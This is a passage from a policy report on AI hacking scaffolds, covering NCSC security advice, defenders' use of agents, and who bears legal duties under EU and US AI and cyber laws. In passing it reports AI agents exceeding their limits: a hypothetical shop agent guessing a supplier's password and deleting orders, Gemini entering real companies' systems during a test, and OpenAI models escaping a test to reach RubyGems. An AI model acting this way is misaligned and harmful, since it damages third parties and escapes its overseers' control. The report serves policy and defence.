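The NCSC judged in November that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen hacking scaffolds do. Three parts of that practice are particularly important against agents.

Patching, or installing software updates that repair known flaws, closes the routes that agents find most easily. Speed matters more now because agents can start attacking soon after a flaw becomes public. KBY Technologies reported that in December the NCSC wanted organisations to patch within hours. Few can do that for every system at once. According to Computer Weekly, the agency prioritises internet-facing systems, then critical security systems if there is capacity left.

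An agent can try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, but a second authentication step, such as a physical security key, stops most of those attempts from succeeding. The same protection should cover administrators' accounts and remote access, because an intruder who gets into either may not need to exploit a software flaw. Keys that programs use to sign in to one another need separate protection, since a program cannot answer a prompt on a phone. These keys should expire, and each should give access to as little as possible.

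The third measure is to take services off the public internet. An administration page that only staff use can sit on a private network, where an outside agent cannot reach it without first breaking in somewhere else. This protects even against undiscovered flaws, which have no patch. But an organisation can only do this if it knows what it has exposed. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that attackers may now need only minutes to find a forgotten key or an API left without protection, mistakes that could previously have stayed hidden for years.

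The agency based "nearly everything" on the incidents it knew of, and it did not publish how often organisations with good security were breached anyway. Its judgement also describes the autumn of 2026. Soon afterwards, two models solved the UK's hardest hacking test on a network with no planted flaw, so standard practice may prevent a smaller share of attacks once criminals have models that strong.

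### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can run agents against their own systems and repair what they find. Nine British government organisations tried this for a month with AI models and a shared set of skills. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*. Some of the weaknesses could have let an outsider bypass a sign-in or run code on a server. The models also followed weaknesses from one service into another, which older scanners could not do. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

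The £32 does not include the time people spent checking and fixing the findings, some of which the organisations already knew about. Defenders are also at a disadvantage when making repairs. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's agent may be unable to tell whether a change made anything safer. Martin also reports Chismon's warning that a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

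Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Organisations can then judge further uses by how much an action could affect and whether they could undo it. By those criteria, searching for flaws is usually acceptable, at least on a copy of the system, and an agent can draft the repair for a person to approve. Letting an agent change a hospital's live network would be much harder to justify.

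### Who cannot keep up

More searching for flaws will produce more patches to install. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI quickly uncovers large numbers of old flaws, The Record reported. A large company can test and install updates through the night, but a small charity may depend on one contractor who visits once a week. When an intruder attacked the Dutch volunteers in September, nobody was awake to read the alert.

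Some systems cannot receive updates because their makers no longer support them. The NCSC advises bringing such a system back into support or replacing it, which can take years if it runs a factory or a laboratory machine. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. That is fair criticism of a profitable company that put off an upgrade, but a small public body may never have had the money. Until it does, it can disconnect the old system from the internet and restrict which other computers may reach it. Governments could pay for replacements in essential services and for shared overnight monitoring, which would protect those organisations from human intruders as well as agents.

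## Who is responsible for a scaffold under AI law

Someone who writes a scaffold and gives it away has almost no obligations under the AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States. Those laws mostly regulate companies that develop large models, and place lighter duties on organisations that use AI. They affect scaffolds indirectly, because model developers have to consider what other people will build around their models.

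Suppose a volunteer in the Netherlands publishes a general-purpose scaffold under an open-source licence without earning anything from it. A German online shop downloads it, connects it to a closed model from an American provider, and uses the agent to answer customers and chase late deliveries. The agent then guesses a password on a supplier's server and deletes a month of orders. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident at Google, whose Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details.

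### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can integrate it into many products. An AI system works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions that affect its surroundings. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as an interface.

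The Act does not mention agents as a category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was still assessing the new risks agents pose.

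A scaffold without a model is harder to classify. It is not a model, because it has no trained weights. It may not be a complete system either, because it cannot produce answers until someone connects a model. The volunteer's scaffold, for example, could not answer customers until the shop connected one. A package that automatically downloads and runs an open-weight model would be much easier to call a system.

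The volunteer has two protections even if the scaffold counts as a system. Most duties on suppliers begin when they place a system on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, shows that the exemption survived this summer's changes. It does not apply when someone places a system on the market or puts it into service for any of these purposes:

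- a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications;
- a practice the Act bans, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- a use with transparency duties, such as talking to the public or generating text and images.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". The transparency exception is especially broad for agents, since many of them talk to people or write text. An author can also lose the exemption by charging for a scaffold or for technical support, but not by posting the scaffold in a public repository.

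A further exemption covers volunteers whose work ends up in someone else's high-risk system. Companies that supply parts for such a system must agree in writing to give its provider the necessary information and technical help, but people who publish tools under an open-source licence do not have to. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among four open-source exemptions in the Act, two of which concern models.

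The EU AI Act's lists of high-risk systems and banned practices do not cover hacking scaffolds as such. The free version of ARTEX would probably be exempt from the Act. The paid edition, ARTEX PRO, would not be exempt if its seller supplied it in the EU, but the seller would still have few duties under the Act.

Legislators could change this by adding a ban, as they did in July for systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such images without significant technical changes. A similar ban on intrusion scaffolds would need an exception for authorised testing. It might still miss unpaid authors, because they do not place anything on the market.

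### The one-third rule for modified models

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than one third of the training compute used for the original model.

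If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier would cross the threshold by using 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 10²² operations would use one six-thousandth of the original compute. The volunteer's scaffold used no training compute, so its share is zero, however much it improves the agent.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used, the threshold is, according to Freshfields, one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for another general-purpose model. A scaffold also falls below these thresholds, even though one scaffold in the earlier comparisons improved performance on short programming problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute.

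The underlying test concerns a modified model, and a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. A lawyer could still argue that a sufficiently powerful scaffold meets the test because it changes what the model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But treating the volunteer as a model provider would create strange duties, such as publishing a summary of training data that the volunteer never saw, so a rule written for systems would make more sense.

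Scaffolds can also affect a model's legal status. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that place it in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category based on factors that include its autonomy and the tools it can access. Evidence that community scaffolds had made a small model unusually capable could therefore support such a decision. The extra duties would fall on the model's provider, not the scaffold's author.

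### What each party owes after the break-in

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) considers this its most consequential change. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Who must follow them | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Suppliers and professional users | 2 February 2025, with new bans on sexual images from 2 December 2026 |
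| General-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Disclosure of AI and marking of its output | Suppliers and some professional users | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to mark output |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Suppliers and professional users | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Suppliers and professional users | 2 August 2028 |

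The volunteer has no duties under these rules after the break-in. The shop is probably both the provider of the AI system, because it assembled the system for its own use, and the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses one. It must help its staff understand AI, and it must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. It may also have to mark text that the agent generates.

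None of these duties would have prevented the break-in. Customer service and delivery checks are not high-risk uses, so the Act does not require the shop to limit the agent's permissions or keep its logs. If the shop used the same agent to sort job applications after December 2027, the shop would need a trained person to oversee the agent and would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It would also have to stop using the agent and inform the authorities if it found a serious risk.

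The shop cannot avoid these duties by blaming its agent. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by AAIF, a foundation that hosts open-source agent projects, states that autonomy does not move responsibility from the company to the agent. Ordinary liability law determines whether the shop must compensate its supplier.

The American company remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. It must document the model and explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build systems with it. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. An open-source licence does not exempt the company from these duties if the model has systemic risk.

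Under the AI Act, serious incidents include serious harm to property, but a month of lost orders may not qualify. The provider might also never hear about the loss, because a deployer's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems and does not begin until December 2027. The deployer is best placed to explain what went wrong, but could lawfully choose not to report it under the Act.

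### Enforcement against model providers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who reserved the strongest of these powers for "extreme cases".

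The office has little staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In its first formal requests for information, the office asked how providers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after release. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

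Soares also found disagreement about models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that the Act is product law built around the moment a product reaches the market. It is difficult to apply to a model that damages a real system before then. The shop's agent is an easier case because its model is already on sale. But an order to withdraw a model works best when the provider runs the model, since nobody can retrieve weights already downloaded.

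### Unpaid developers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw's exploitation.

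The volunteer is outside the Act because publishing open-source software without trying to make money from it is not a commercial activity. People who contribute code to somebody else's project are also outside the Act. The shop does not become a manufacturer just by running the scaffold internally. A company that sells a product containing the scaffold is a manufacturer, and it must check that the scaffold does not make the product insecure. If it finds a flaw in the scaffold, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it develops.

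The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, not individuals, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation would probably count as one. A steward must have a security policy that covers how it handles flaws, and must cooperate with regulators. It may also have to report exploited flaws, depending on its role in the software's development. Regulators cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

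This division is sensible for general scaffolds because a volunteer can publish code without hiring a lawyer, while a company that profits from the code has to examine it. But the Act concerns weaknesses in the scaffold itself, such as the backdoor in a copy of ARTEX. It does not address ARTEX's ability to break into someone else's server, which its author intended.

### California, New York and federal policy

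California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. Their main thresholds and reporting rules, after New York amended its law in 2026, are:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
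| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes towards its threshold, but a scaffold adds nothing to that total. Neither law would impose duties on the volunteer or the shop, even if both were based in California.

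The model provider would have duties if it was large enough, but it would not have to report the break-in as a catastrophe. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most other attacks with ARTEX would also fall far below this threshold.

SB 53 affects scaffolds mainly through the safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and when a modified model needs new disclosures. A developer that promises to test its model with strong scaffolds can face a penalty if it does not. But the law leaves much of the method to the developer, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by making vague promises.

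In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them. Neither step repealed the laws in California or New York, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and recommendations to Congress are not binding. The two steps also created no compute threshold and no duty for scaffold authors.

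### How model testing takes scaffolds into account

The EU code of practice is the most detailed public guide to how model providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to Soares, their commitments include "reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents" and adding safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

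The code's safety chapter takes scaffolds into account at three stages:

1. Before release, evaluators must use strong elicitation methods. They have to match the methods that a realistic attacker could use, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to connect.
2. After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model. The code suggests several methods, including watching software repositories, public forums and known malware.
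3. If new tools or uses materially undermine the original safety assessment, the provider must update it. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

If the volunteer's scaffold suddenly made agents much better at breaking into servers, a provider following the code could not ignore it just because an outsider wrote it. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The provider has to notice changes important enough to make its earlier conclusions unreliable, though it does not have to test every scaffold on GitHub. The code leaves room for disagreement about when a change is that important.

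The code also requires a provider to decide who is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the risk management works. The people responsible need enough money, staff, information and computing power. A provider could make one of them responsible for tracking community scaffolds, but the code does not create a role for this.

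AI laboratories make similar promises in their own frameworks, although their triggers for new tests differ. Google DeepMind says in its September 2025 framework that its evaluators try to give models suitable scaffolds, so that tests also reflect the systems others will probably build. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when the company deploys an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, or when it significantly changes how it deploys an existing model. Neither trigger clearly applies when an outside developer publishes a better scaffold for a model OpenAI released months earlier.

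Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to covering that case. It required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, even if the company had not trained a larger model. A time limit is easier to apply than a judgement about whether a scaffold is important, but a scaffold like ARTEX can spread widely in less than six months.

### Proposals for reform

Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for a fundamental shift in oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. This layer is mostly the scaffold. Jiménez Santamaría (2026), in *What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy*, gives a practical reason to focus there, which is that a model's outputs are not fully predictable, while the software around it can enforce fixed limits. The German shop could have used such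 a limit to keep its agent off the supplier's server.

Fixed limits work less well when the user wants the agent to cause harm, because that user can delete them from an open scaffold. They are also incomplete when agents from several organisations interact. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures are then beyond any single organisation's control. The following proposals place duties on other people or provide public help instead of relying entirely on the scaffold's settings.

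A regulator could require model providers to run a small set of tests with leading community scaffolds every month. Suppose a model scored 30% on a hacking test before release, and its provider considers 50% dangerous. If a new scaffold raises the score to 38%, the provider could run its full tests before the score reaches 50%.

Providers could object that new scaffolds appear constantly and that full tests are expensive. A short monthly test would answer much of this objection, because only a large increase in capability would trigger full tests. Providers could also object that they would learn an open-weight model had become dangerous only after losing control of the copies. This is harder to answer because retesting cannot bring back the weights, but an early result could warn defenders and lead the developer to hold back or change its next model.

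A national cybersecurity agency could monitor popular open-source hacking scaffolds, test them with current models and look for exposed consoles. If it found evidence like the ARTEX attackers' open folders, it could privately warn likely targets and GitHub within days.

Developers may reasonably fear that the government will treat them as suspects for publishing security tools. Publicity could also lead criminals to a scaffold they had not heard of, as may have happened with ARTEX. The agency should therefore examine only public code and systems already visible on the internet, and should not keep a general register of authors. It could share its findings with defenders first and publish them once attackers were using the scaffold widely. Some developers would still object to a government testing their work, but foreign governments and criminals can test public code too.

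Legislators could require companies that sell a hacking scaffold, or rent it out as a ready-to-use service, to verify their customers, keep sales records and respond to reports of abuse. These duties could cover the seller of ARTEX PRO and ThreatBook, which already restricts its closed edition to verified companies. Volunteers who publish general-purpose scaffolds for free would remain exempt.

A customer who fails the check can still use a free fork. Strict rules might therefore burden careful companies while sending their least trustworthy customers to software with no checks. But paid versions may offer support, hosting and regular updates that an unskilled attacker would struggle to replace, so denying those services would have some value even if the code remained free. As with verified access to models, the rules should leave independent testers a way to qualify.

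Governments could pay independent specialists to review widely used scaffolds, fix dangerous flaws and recommend safer default settings. The Cyber Resilience Act already allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that attest to the security of open-source software. AI should make some of this work cheaper, but people would still have to check the findings and fix the flaws.

Paying to improve a scaffold could also help attackers, especially if it was designed for hacking. Public money should therefore go first to general scaffolds such as OpenClaw, where safer defaults protect many ordinary users. For a hacking scaffold, reviewers could instead study how to detect its traffic and give the results to defenders. The volunteer in the example would probably welcome a review that made the scaffold ask for confirmation before signing in to an unfamiliar server. The shop could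 still switch that setting off, but others could then hold it responsible for that decision.
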